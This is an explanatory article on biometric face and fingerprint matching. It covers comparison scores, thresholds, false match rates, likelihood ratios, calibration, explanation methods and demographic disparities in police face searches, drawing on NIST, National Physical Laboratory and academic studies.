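# Automated biometric decisions, human review, and what operators must understand about matching

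## How does a biometric system compare two people?

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from physical or behavioural characteristics, most often the face, fingerprints or iris. A biometric system compares a new sample with one or more stored records, calculates a score for how similar they are, and reports a match if the score is high enough. Phones, passport gates, casinos and police forces all use such systems, but some act on a match at once, while others have a person check it first. This raises the questions of when a system's result may take effect without human review, and what a reviewer must understand for the review to protect anyone.

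Unlocking a phone by face is an everyday example of a biometric decision made without human review. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, an iPhone projects thousands of infrared dots onto a face to make a depth map, which it turns into a mathematical representation. A protected part of the processor compares this with the representation it stored when the owner set up the phone. If the two are close enough, the phone unlocks. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* gives the chance that a random stranger could unlock the phone as less than one in a million with a single enrolled appearance. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. After five failed attempts, the phone requires a passcode.

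A person should check the results of a police face search. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, described the British procedure in a 2026 briefing. Police take a picture of a suspect from CCTV, a phone or social media and compare it with the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The system lists the most similar images, and an operator verifies any match before it goes to the investigating officers. Police ran 252,798 such searches in 2024. The search uses much the same arithmetic as unlocking a phone, but an unlocking error usually delays the phone's owner by a few seconds, whereas a search error can make a suspect of someone who was never near the crime.

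### From the camera to the template

A face recognition algorithm has three parts, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A detector finds the face in a picture and crops it, a feature extractor turns the face into numbers, and a comparator measures how close two sets of numbers are. The system records one sample of a person at enrolment and later compares it with the probe, a new sample that someone submits.

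Many systems check the quality of a sample before they use it. According to the National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010), if a cooperative person's sample is poor, the system usually captures another, up to a fixed number of attempts. If none is good enough, the system either uses the best one or declares a "failure to acquire", in which case the operator uses another method, such as a card and PIN or a guard who looks at a photograph. Lighting alone can cause problems. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* describes how one border kiosk after another rejected the face of Greg Fiumara, a fingerprint researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), until he tried one in a corner where less light reflected off his shaved head.

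Police cannot always get a second picture. The only available image for a watchlist, a set of stored records of people someone is looking for, may be a bad one. The manager then has to choose between storing it, which reduces later accuracy, and having no record of that person. Human inspectors also cannot always judge which images suit the algorithm. *Quality Measures in Biometric Systems* (2021) gives the example of an inspector who passes a face or iris image because it is sharp, when the algorithm works on low frequencies (the broad patterns of light and dark) and makes no use of the sharpness.

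The next step is feature extraction, which differs for fingerprints and faces. The classic features of a fingerprint are minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks. A system can record the position and direction of each point. An examiner who doubts the result can then find the same points in both prints and check whether they agree. Not every fingerprint system uses minutiae. Apple's sensor discards them and maps the angles at which the ridges flow.

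In an early face recognition system, built in the 1960s by Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues, human experts marked landmarks on a photograph and a computer compared 20 distances derived from them, such as the width of the mouth. Current systems use a neural network, a computation in many layers. According to the National Academies, developers train the network on labelled photographs of anywhere from tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. Training adjusts the network's settings so that pictures of one person yield similar numbers and pictures of different people do not. In use, the software shrinks the cropped face to perhaps 112 by 112 pixels. Each layer combines the output of the layer before, and the last one produces a list of numbers called the template, which the system stores and compares. Nobody chose what each number should represent, so the template is not a list of facial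 measurements like those in Bledsoe's system.

A fingerprint examiner can check the minutiae that a system relied on, but a person reviewing a face match cannot check the template in the same way. In practice, the reviewer makes a second comparison by eye, using partly different evidence. Hair and skin pores are lost at the resolution the network uses, and small scars and moles often are too, so a mole that decides the question for the reviewer may not have affected the system's score.

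### From two templates to a decision

The comparator is usually a short piece of code. It treats each template as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance or the angle between two arrows. A toy version with only two dimensions shows the principle. Suppose that every template consists of two numbers whose squares add up to 1, so that every arrow has length 1. One common score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. To get it, multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, and add the results. Let the stored template be (0.6, 0.8), and let two probes arrive:

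- Probe A is (0.8, 0.6). The score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.
- Probe B is (−0.6, 0.8). The score is 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28.

Probe A lies about 16 degrees from the stored template and probe B about 74 degrees. A system that measured the straight-line distance between the arrow tips would rank the probes the same way, because a smaller angle between arrows of equal length always means a shorter distance.

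The system reports a match if the comparison score is at or above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.5 makes probe A a match and probe B a non-match, but thresholds of 0.3 or 0.9 would give the same results. The system's owner chooses the threshold, often on the supplier's advice. A threshold that reduces one kind of error increases another.

Commercial algorithms follow the same pattern on a larger scale. For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), Britain's National Physical Laboratory searched pictures of 401 people against about 180,000 stored images. When the person had a stored record, it always ranked first, with a score between 3,981 and 18,922. When the person had none, the most similar stranger scored between 1,077 and 3,051. A threshold of 3,500 falls between these ranges and gave the right answer in every search. Ordinary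 use will be harder, because the test pictures were mostly good and the laboratory left out comparisons between one pair of identical twins, whose scores fell in the range typical of two pictures of the same person.

Each product scores matches on its own scale. A threshold of 3,500 suits this algorithm and some British police cameras use 0.6, but neither figure is a percentage chance that two pictures show the same person. Some systems hide the score. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, an app that uses an iPhone to check its user receives only the result, which is whether the check succeeded. Other systems, the National Research Council notes, treat a middle band of scores as indeterminate and ask the person to try again or to see a guard.

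*Introduction and Fundamental Concepts*, the opening chapter of the National Research Council's book, states that biometrics "measures similarity, not identity". A match supports the inference that the person now at the sensor also gave the earlier sample. Even a correct match with a high score does not establish that the name on the stored record is right.

### One claimed identity, or a whole gallery

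The phone compares its user with one enrolled owner. This is verification, or one-to-one comparison. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020) gives the standard definition as the "process of confirming a biometric claim through biometric comparison". The police search is identification, or one-to-many comparison. The system compares the probe with a gallery, the whole collection of stored records. The simplest method is to run the one-to-one comparison against every record and sort the scores, but some products use faster search structures whose scores differ from direct comparison scores.

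Official names do not always reflect this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes how the US Traveler Verification Service takes a live photograph of a passenger and searches it against a database of existing pictures, which despite the service's name is identification.

An identification search returns a candidate list, the most similar records in order of score. The maximum number of candidates and the threshold control what appears on the list. Where the owner sets a meaningful threshold, the list may well be empty, which means that nobody in the gallery is similar enough. Criminal investigators usually work without a meaningful threshold. The system then returns its top candidates whether or not the person is in the gallery, and the reviewer has to decide whether any of them is right. In the notation of NIST (2019), a threshold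 of zero means "investigation" and anything higher means "identification". The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates for searches after a crime, and of up to six when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches at once.

Live facial recognition is also a form of identification, and it uses a threshold. Cameras in a public place capture the faces of passers-by, and the system searches for each face in a watchlist. If a score reaches the threshold, the system alerts police near the camera, who decide what to do. Most passers-by are not on the list, so the correct result is usually no alert.

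### The errors and their rates

A comparison can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, the system reports that samples from two people come from the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to match two samples from the same person. To measure how often each error happens, testers need pairs of samples whose sources they already know. Both samples in a mated pair come from one person, while those in a non-mated pair come from two. The false match rate is the share of non-mated pairs that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of mated pairs that score below it.

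These rates describe single comparisons. A search involves thousands or millions of them, and what matters to the person searched for is the outcome of the whole search. Testers therefore count searches. A mated search is one for a person who has a record in the gallery, and a non-mated search is one for a person who has none. With N for the number of records in the gallery, R for the maximum number of candidates and T for the threshold, the National Physical Laboratory's definitions come to this:

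- True positive identification rate, TPIR(N, R, T) = mated searches that return the right record ÷ all mated searches.
- False positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ all non-mated searches.

The second formula omits R because one wrong candidate is enough to count as an error. N appears in both because a larger gallery holds more people who might resemble the probe. Some testers report the false negative identification rate, which is the share of mated searches that miss the right record and equals 1 − TPIR. NIST applies the same rates to fingerprint searches.

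An investigative search has no threshold, so every non-mated search (one for a person who is not in the database) returns a full list of wrong people, and the machine's false positive identification rate is 100 percent. The National Academies make this point and conclude that human review is an integral part of such a system. Until a reviewer has examined the list, nobody on it has been declared a match, so a detective who takes the top candidate as "the match" has misread the output.

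### From a match to an action

A comparison decision is a judgment about whether two samples come from the same person. The consequential action is what someone then does to the person being checked, such as admitting, refusing, stopping or arresting them. The same comparison decision can lead to opposite actions. At an office door, a match lets a person in, so a false match admits an impostor. In a benefits office that checks whether an applicant has already registered under another name, a match gets the application refused, so a false match turns away an honest claimant.

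The older terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" don't clearly separate the comparison from the action that follows it. Biometric Update, a trade publication, pointed out in July 2026 that their meaning depends on whether the person claims to be in the database or claims not to be. "False match" and "false non-match" describe only the comparison result.

A fully automated decision is a comparison decision that leads to a consequential action with no person judging the case first. Automation ranges from machines that only offer suggestions to machines that make decisions of this kind. The best-known scale, which Parasuraman and colleagues devised for automation in general, has ten levels, and *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces it. Four levels are enough for biometrics, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the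 person does nothing.

| Degree | The person's part | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine acts | None | The action goes ahead | A phone unlocks |
| The machine acts and a person can intervene | May stop or reverse the action | The action goes ahead | A gate opens while an officer watches |
| A person must confirm | Accepts or rejects a reported match | No action follows | Police receive a live alert |
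| The machine only suggests | Picks a candidate, or none | No action follows | Investigators receive a candidate list |

One installation can fit two rows at once. At an automated passport gate, a traveller whom the machine accepts walks through without meeting anyone, while one whom it rejects goes to an officer, who compares the face with the document. Only acceptance is fully automated. An officer therefore reviews a false non-match at the gate, but nobody reviews a false match unless an officer happens to notice it.

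The degree of automation can also vary between stages of the process. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four functions that can be automated to different degrees, namely acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar scheme for biometrics, which assigns separate levels of automation to capture, signal processing, storage, comparison and decision. On such a scheme, the live police camera is almost wholly automatic up to the alert and wholly human after it, so calling it "automated" or "human-controlled" conveys little unless the stage is named.

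Dekker and Woods objected that scales of this kind make it look as though a designer could simply pick a level, on the assumption that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. The objection applies most strongly to the third row of the table. An officer who must confirm an alert has a different task from one searching a crowd with a photograph, because the machine has already picked out one face and marked it as similar. Requiring a person to confirm the alert gives that person the final decision, but does not guarantee that they compare the faces before making it.

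## What does a comparison score tell an operator?

An officer who has to confirm an alert may see a number beside the two faces, such as 0.95. This number only measures how similar the two templates are, on a scale the supplier chose. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that both pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how often strangers reach the same score and on what else connects the candidate to the case.

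### Why 0.95 is not a 95 percent chance

Digital Barriers warns in *What is the match score and what should my threshold be?* that its match score "is not a percentage value". The company's software can give scores from −1 to 1, but in normal operation they lie between −0.1 and 0.85, so two ordinary photographs of one person would hardly ever score 0.95. Its applications use a default threshold of 0.6, which the company calls very high.

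Aware's *Comparison Scores* describes a different scale, on which the score s equals −log10(false match rate). One in 10,000 comparisons between strangers scores 4 or higher, and one in a million scores 6 or higher. The score doesn't indicate how often the system misses the right person, which depends on the quality of the pictures. Anyone who uses the product for both verification and identification could also misread the score, because in a search the software lowers it by the logarithm of the gallery size. A pair of faces that scores 7 in a one-to-one check scores only about 1 in a search of a million records.

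Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, ran several systems on the same 200,000 pairs of photographs, half of them mated (showing the same person). For each system they found the threshold at which 0.1 percent of the non-mated pairs counted as matches. It was 0.19 for AdaFace, a specialised face recognition network, and 0.95 for Qwen3-VL, a general model for images and text asked to rate similarity from 0 to 1. At those thresholds AdaFace recognised 94 percent of the mated pairs and Qwen3-VL 84.5 percent. A match at AdaFace's threshold of 0.19 was therefore slightly better evidence that two photographs showed the same person than a match at Qwen3-VL's threshold of 0.95.

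To interpret a score, an operator needs to know how the product scores mated pairs and how it scores non-mated pairs. These two distributions usually overlap. A score that is common among mated pairs and very rare among non-mated pairs is strong evidence that the pair is mated, while a score in the overlap is weak evidence. Edakoth and colleagues compared four commercial algorithms that used different scales. They ran each algorithm on passport-style pictures of about 2,000 people and recorded the scores that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. They could then compare the algorithms at equal false match rates rather than by raw score.

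### From a score to the odds of identity

Forensic scientists combine the two distributions into one number, the likelihood ratio, which compares two hypotheses. In *Embedding Aggregation for Forensic Facial Comparison* (2023), the hypotheses are that both images show the same person and that they show two different people from the same population.

likelihood ratio = probability of the score if it is one person ÷ probability of the score if it is two people

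Suppose that 20 percent of mated pairs score in a narrow band around the officer's result, and that 0.002 percent of non-mated pairs do. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.00002 = 10,000, so the score is 10,000 times more probable if the pictures show one person than if they show two. To find how probable it is that they show one person, the officer also needs the prior odds, which are the odds of identity on everything except the comparison:

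posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose police have a picture from a street camera and nothing else links the candidate to the crime. If a million other people could equally well be the person in the picture, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 10,000 gives posterior odds of 1 to 100, or about a 1 percent chance that the candidate is the right person. Counting people gives the same answer. About 20 of the million strangers (0.002 percent) would score in the band, and the right person has a 20 percent chance of doing so, so the expected count is 0.2 right people for every 20 wrong ones.

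Now suppose police had already found the candidate's bank card at the scene and thought the picture was as likely as not to show the candidate. The prior odds are then even, and the same score from the same system gives posterior odds of 10,000 to 1.

Treating a likelihood ratio of 10,000 as odds of 10,000 to 1 that the suspect is the right person is the prosecutor's fallacy. The two are equal only when the prior odds are even. No algorithm can work out the prior odds from two pictures, because those odds depend on the rest of the case.

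Examiners who compare faces by eye often express the strength of evidence in words. On one scale, "strong support" means a likelihood ratio between 1,000 and 10,000. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, checked such wording against the results of earlier tests. In one test, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs of faces. For the pair that drew the most support, 30 examiners chose "strong support", but the researchers calculated a likelihood ratio of only about 27 from all the answers. They conclude that examiners' language overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude. The test's organisers had picked the pairs partly for their difficulty, so easier cases might justify higher ratios, but an operator should not assume that an expert's "strong" means a likelihood ratio in the thousands.

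### Why the top candidate may be a stranger

A ranked list always has a top candidate, even when the person searched for has no record in the gallery. Idiap's *Biometrics*, an introduction from a Swiss research institute, distinguishes closed-set identification, in which everyone searched for has a record, from open-set identification, in which some do not. A police search is normally open-set, because police may never have photographed the culprit. The system must then determine whether the person has a record before it can identify which one is theirs, and ranking helps only with the second step. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, every search for someone without a record ranked a stranger first, and only the low score indicated that this was the wrong person.

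In a large gallery, the top-ranked candidate can score high and still be a stranger. On Aware's scale, only one in a million comparisons between strangers reaches a score of 6. A search of a million records makes a million comparisons, so on average one stranger will reach that score, and a 6 is unremarkable. Aware calls such a score "all but guaranteed" in a gallery of that size, which slightly overstates the odds, because there is more than a one-in-three chance that no stranger reaches it if the comparisons are independent.

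Aware also offers a formula for the chance that an accepted match is false, gallery size ÷ 10^s, where s is the score. For a score of 6 in a gallery of 10,000 people, the result is 1 percent. But if the person sought is not in the gallery, every match is false, so the chance is 100 percent. The formula gives roughly the chance that at least one stranger in the gallery would score that high. It leaves out the prior odds, which here include the chance that the right person is in the gallery, so an operator who treats the result as the chance that a match is false commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

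### What raises or lowers a score

Two pictures of one person never produce quite the same template, and some differences between pictures lower the score a lot. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, report that ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, was correct for 99.8 percent of pairs in a standard set of web pictures. Its accuracy was 96.0 percent on a set with large age gaps, 94.5 percent on one with different poses, 93.7 percent on one with varied facial hair and 84.4 percent on one with varied lighting.

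Some commercial systems handle pose much better. Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, tested one on 10,000 pairs that included surveillance pictures and extreme poses. It recognised 99.7 percent of the mated pairs and rejected every non-mated one.

Blur and low resolution still cause face recognition systems to miss matches. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) used artificial faces to test a commercial system that forensic laboratories use. At a threshold that accepted 0.1 percent of pairs showing different people, the system missed 13 percent of pairs showing the same person when the pictures were good, 17 percent when they imitated CCTV stills and 44 percent when they imitated frames of CCTV video. A low score from a blurred frame is therefore poor evidence that the person in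 it is not the suspect. Investigators can sometimes get better results by discarding blurred or obstructed frames. If they have several photographs of the suspect, *A framework for forensic face recognition* proposes choosing those that work best with the quality of the CCTV picture.

Family resemblance, by contrast, raises the scores of different people. Geradts imitated twins by generating a second face from the same written description. The systems matched 47 to 66 percent of these pairs on passport photographs. Among pairs of look-alikes, 7 to 9 percent received a likelihood ratio above 100 in favour of being the same person. These pairs are not real siblings, as Geradts points out, so the figures do not carry over to families.

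Resemblance also affects the likelihood ratio. In the usual ratio, the alternative to the suspect is a random member of the population. If the defence says the person in the picture is the suspect's brother, the comparison has to be with brothers. Suppose 2 percent of pairs of brothers score in the band from the earlier example. The likelihood ratio then drops from 10,000 to 0.2 ÷ 0.02 = 10, although neither the pictures nor the score has changed.

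### How scientists calibrate scores, and where calibration fails

Calibration is the step that turns a score into a likelihood ratio. A laboratory runs many mated and non-mated pairs through the system and fits a curve to the scores. One common method, logistic regression, assumes a straight line:

log10(likelihood ratio) = a + b × score

The computer chooses a and b so that the ratios agree as well as possible with the known answers. Few pairs have very high or very low scores to support the line, so careful laboratories cap the ratio at those extremes. They then test the result on people whose pictures they did not use for fitting.

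The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, is a standard measure of how well a system's likelihood ratios perform. Each mated pair receives a penalty of log2(1 + 1/LR), where LR is the likelihood ratio, and each non-mated pair receives a penalty of log2(1 + LR). Cllr is the mean of the average penalties for the two kinds of pair. For a mated pair, a ratio of 1,000 gives a penalty close to 0, while a ratio of 1/1,000 gives a penalty of about 10. A system that always output a ratio of 1, and so gave no information, would have a Cllr of 1.

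According to the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, forensic face comparison is moving from statements such as "it is a match" to likelihood ratios, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) strongly recommends. But an earlier review, *Automated face recognition in forensic science*, found that the use of automatic scores in court still lacked standard methods and enough testing on realistic material.

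A calibration's reliability depends on how closely its reference data match the case. *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023) states that the laboratory needs a substantial amount of data that resemble the case in image quality and demographic group. Few large sets of surveillance pictures with known identities exist, so Geradts generated 4,991 artificial people in 18 ancestry groups and made passport photographs, CCTV stills and video of each. Geradts then ran eight face recognition systems on them and fitted one calibration for everybody.

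The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On CCTV stills and video, the likelihood ratios were too high for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and too low for European ones, with more than a fivefold difference between the extremes. If the correct ratio were 1,000 in both cases, the reported ratio would on average be about 2,100 for an Indonesian suspect and about 390 for a Northern European one, leaving aside any error that affects all groups alike. The overall Cllr does not show these differences because it averages over the groups.

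The direction of the error seems more certain than its size. Two sets of real photographs also gave ratios that were too high for Indian faces and too low for white ones. The error was about as large as on the artificial faces in one set and about a third as large in the other, which had better pictures. On artificial faces from a second image generator, it was half as large as on those from the first. A separate calibration for each group is not an easy fix, since it did not improve the overall Cllr and would require the laboratory to establish the suspect's ancestry first.

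Validation can also go wrong before any comparison takes place. At its default minimum face size, the commercial system found no face in 22 percent of Geradts's images. Most of the missed faces were small ones from CCTV and video. A laboratory that kept the default would have left out many of the hardest images without noticing, and reported accuracy only for the rest.

However, reference data do not have to come from the same cameras as the case. Geradts applied a calibration for artificial CCTV stills to real surveillance pictures of 130 people. That calibration had a Cllr of 0.020, against 0.018 for one fitted to the real pictures. This worked after Geradts corrected each score by comparing it with the scores the same picture received against 600 unrelated faces. A variant that used only the 100 highest of those scores was less safe, because it gave 4 to 7 percent of the non-mated pairs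 a ratio above 1, which counts as evidence that two different people are the same person. Geradts chose the successful combination after trying several, so it still needs a test on other cameras.

### Can an operator see what the network used?

Even a well-calibrated score does not show why two faces matched. An operator might reasonably want to know whether the match was based on the shape of the eyes or on a pair of glasses. The operator cannot determine this by looking at the faces, because the network does not use every detail that a person sees. Different algorithms may also rely on different features, according to Edakoth and colleagues.

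Researchers have tried to explain scores with heat maps, which colour the parts of a face that contributed most. Some methods cover parts of the face, repeat the comparison and record how much the score changes. One, xFace, needs 2,260 runs of the network for a single map, which took about a minute on an ordinary processor in tests by Ozturk and colleagues. For a search, *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) proposes a map for each of the top candidates. But maps can be incomplete. Those in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) can show only local similarities, and miss the shape of the face and the colour of the skin.

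A map that highlights the eyes and nose looks sensible whether or not the network relied on them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) concludes from earlier work that inspecting maps by eye is not enough, since some methods can produce maps that hardly depend on the network's settings. Researchers therefore use two tests. In a deletion test, they remove the highlighted parts first and see how quickly the score falls. In an insertion test, they start from a blurred picture, restore the highlighted parts first and see how quickly the score rises. A good map should give a low average score in the deletion test and a high one in the insertion test.

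Ozturk and colleagues included random maps as a baseline, which scored 0.66 on both the deletion and insertion tests. A method called xSSAB scored 0.48 on deletion, but its 0.66 on insertion was no better than chance. xFace did better, scoring 0.28 on deletion and 0.79 on insertion, although its maps were also no better than chance for some individual pairs. *FAME* (2026) reports a newer method that matches or beats several older ones on most of the paper's face tests.

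It is unclear how much such results prove. A face with holes in it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the score may fall because the picture is odd rather than because the missing part mattered. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that different tests often rank the same methods differently, and described a deliberately wrong kind of map that outscored leading methods. *Explainable Face Recognition* (2020), which offered the first broad benchmark for faces, named the lack of known correct explanations to test against as a central difficulty.

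Another approach is to build a network whose score splits into parts. Ozturk and colleagues cut each face into 33 overlapping patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers and averaged the lists to get the template. Because each template is an average, the product of two templates is, apart from a scaling factor, the average of the products of all 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs of patches. Each patch's contribution is therefore part of the calculation and doesn't have to be estimated afterwards. The best version with these small patches averaged 95.2 percent accuracy over seven test sets, compared with 95.1 percent for ArcFace. An operator could see which areas made the score high, but not what the network found similar about an eye or a chin.

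Explanations in words are easier to read and perhaps easier to believe. Estrada-Real and colleagues asked models for a written reason with each score. In one case the model Gemma wrongly gave two different people a score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical, a specific description that fitted the pictures. Sony and colleagues also found a case in which GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, correctly matched a profile with a frontal view but cited details that the pictures could not confirm. Giving the model the scores and decisions of face recognition systems improved its answers but did not reliably improve its reasons. *Found in Translation* (2025) gives the language model a smaller job. Other software first tabulates how much each area of the face contributed, and the model only puts that table into words.

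None of these face studies measured whether reviewers catch more false matches when they see an explanation. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* only describes a plan to use its maps in this way. Evidence from other research is mixed. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that heat maps helped experts working in their own fields. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* found that a visual explanation did not protect students who were given wrong advice about job applicants. The second result is closer to the reviewer's problem, because a system that reports a false match is giving the reviewer wrong advice.

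An operator can learn more about when a system fails than about why it matched one particular pair. *From understanding to justifying* argues that tested reliability can justify the use of AI evidence even where nobody fully understands the model. In *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, RichardWebster, Kwon and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to find an algorithm's limits. They start with people whom the algorithm recognises without error, degrade their pictures step by step, and record how often it still ranks the right person first. The resulting curve shows how much blur, for example, the algorithm can tolerate. An operator can compare a new CCTV picture with that curve before deciding how far to trust the score.

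## What changes when the threshold is moved?

Raising the threshold removes some false matches, but it also makes the system miss more of the people it should recognise. Lowering it does the opposite. The system's owner can send middling scores to a human reviewer, but still has to decide which scores count as middling. Because the two errors harm different people, choosing a threshold is a policy decision as well as a technical one. In a police search, a false match can bring suspicion on an innocent person whose picture is in the database, while a miss can harm a victim by leaving the crime unsolved.

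### How one error replaces the other

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures this exchange for Cognitec's algorithm, which British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used the same pictures as in its Idemia test, showing 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery again held about 180,000 "filler" images, real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 mated searches, for people who had a record in the gallery, and 3,914 non-mated searches, for people who had none.

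Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right record first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. The table gives the results with a threshold. Its second column shows how often a mated search returned the right record, and the remaining columns show how often a non-mated search returned a stranger's record.

| Threshold | Right record returned | Stranger returned, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
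|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

As the threshold falls, the number of extra false matches for each additional person found rises steeply. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more people per 1,000 mated searches and returns a stranger in only 2 more of every 1,000 non-mated searches. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds 3 more people per 1,000 mated searches and returns a stranger in 195 more of every 1,000 non-mated searches.

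The balance also depends on how often the person sought is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and lower the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80. If 900 of the searches are for people in the database, police gain about 14 correct matches, and 2 or 3 more searches return a stranger. If only 100 are, police gain 1 or 2 correct matches, and about 22 more searches return a stranger. Police cannot know the share in advance, because they search when they do not know who the person is. Even if they knew it, they would have to judge how many false leads one correct lead is worth. A detective investigating a murder might well judge this differently from the people whose pictures are in the database.

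Results in ordinary police work are probably worse than those in the table. The test pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. For 28 pictures where the first search gave an odd result, the testers could also mark the eyes by hand and search again. Blur lowers the scores of mated pairs, so a threshold of 0.90, which missed 8 percent of people in this test, could miss far more on CCTV stills. The laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures.

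### Why a larger gallery produces more false matches

A threshold that suits a small gallery may be far too low for a large one. Let f be the false match rate of a single comparison and N the number of records. A search avoids a false match only if all N comparisons avoid one. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times, which gives:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

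expected number of false matches = N × f

Suppose f is one in a million, roughly the rate Apple gives for a stranger unlocking a phone. The chance that a search returns at least one false match is then about 1 percent in a gallery of 10,000 records, and about 16 percent in a gallery of 180,000, the size the laboratory used. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says the Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images. A search of that many records would return about 19 false matches on average, and almost always at least one. To reduce the chance to 1 percent, f would have to be about one in 1.9 billion.

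Comparisons in a real search are not independent, because they all use the same probe and some faces resemble many others. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a test of live cameras for the same laboratory, found 12 false matches in about 4,000 passes by volunteers, and seven people accounted for all 12. When errors cluster like this, fewer searches go wrong than the formula predicts, but those that do tend to return several strangers. The expected number of false matches is still N × f, because that calculation does not require independence.

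Records in the gallery are not independent of each other either. The 180,000 filler images show only about 116,000 people, so someone who resembles the probe may appear on the candidate list twice. The risk of false candidates also depends on who is in the gallery. Most false candidates in the laboratory's test had the same ethnicity and gender as the person in the probe, so adding a million pictures of old men would do little to raise the risk in a search for a young woman.

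The formula is still useful as a warning. At a threshold of 0.80, 2.7 percent of non-mated searches returned a stranger from a database of 180,000 images. If the database held 19 million images and every search carried the same risk, the figure would be about 94 percent. But the risk varied widely between searches in the test, so the true figure could be much lower.

### Who bears the false matches and the misses

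At a threshold of 0.80, the average of 2.7 percent combines very different rates. A non-mated search returned a stranger for 0.04 percent of White subjects, 4.0 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of Black subjects. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women but 0.4 percent for Black men. It was also higher for people aged 21 to 29, at 5.2 percent, than for those over 41, at 0.1 percent. The same threshold applied to everybody, but the algorithm gave higher scores to pictures of two different Black women than to pictures of two different White men.

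The gap between White subjects and the others is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain. The standard error of the rate for White subjects is as large as the rate itself, and the rate for Black women is based on only 60 women. Ratios such as "100 times as likely" could therefore change a great deal in another test.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives for every group, but the algorithm then missed some groups more often than others. It returned the right record for 97.9 percent of Asian subjects, 91.3 percent of White subjects and 86.9 percent of Black subjects (83.0 percent of Black men). A miss does not harm a suspect, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test notes that police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and in those cases a miss harms the person sought or the family.

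A threshold can reduce the number of false candidates in every group while making their distribution less equal. When the laboratory weighted the probes equally among the six groups and used no threshold, Black women made up 20 percent of the top-ranked strangers and White men 13 percent. With a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 37 and 4 percent. But only about a third of the non-mated searches returned anyone at that threshold, so fewer Black women appeared at the top of a list than with no threshold.

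Whom police search for can matter more than the algorithm. The laboratory recalculated its results as if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. Black women make up about 1 percent of the arrests in its figures, but would be 9 percent of the top-ranked strangers at a threshold of 0.70. White men make up 69 percent of the arrests and would be 29 percent of those strangers. These shares do not apply to the real database, because a sixth of the images in the test gallery showed Black women, and a gallery of people whom police have arrested would contain a much smaller share.

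Other algorithms show such differences too. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that they persist in the latest American tests of one-to-one comparison. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology: 291,341 UK police searches* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites an example from the Federation of American Scientists. With the leading system in March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among women over 65 from West Africa as among men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. That ratio compares two narrowly defined groups, so it is little help in estimating the average difference between women and men or between Africans and Europeans.

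### The dispute over the police threshold

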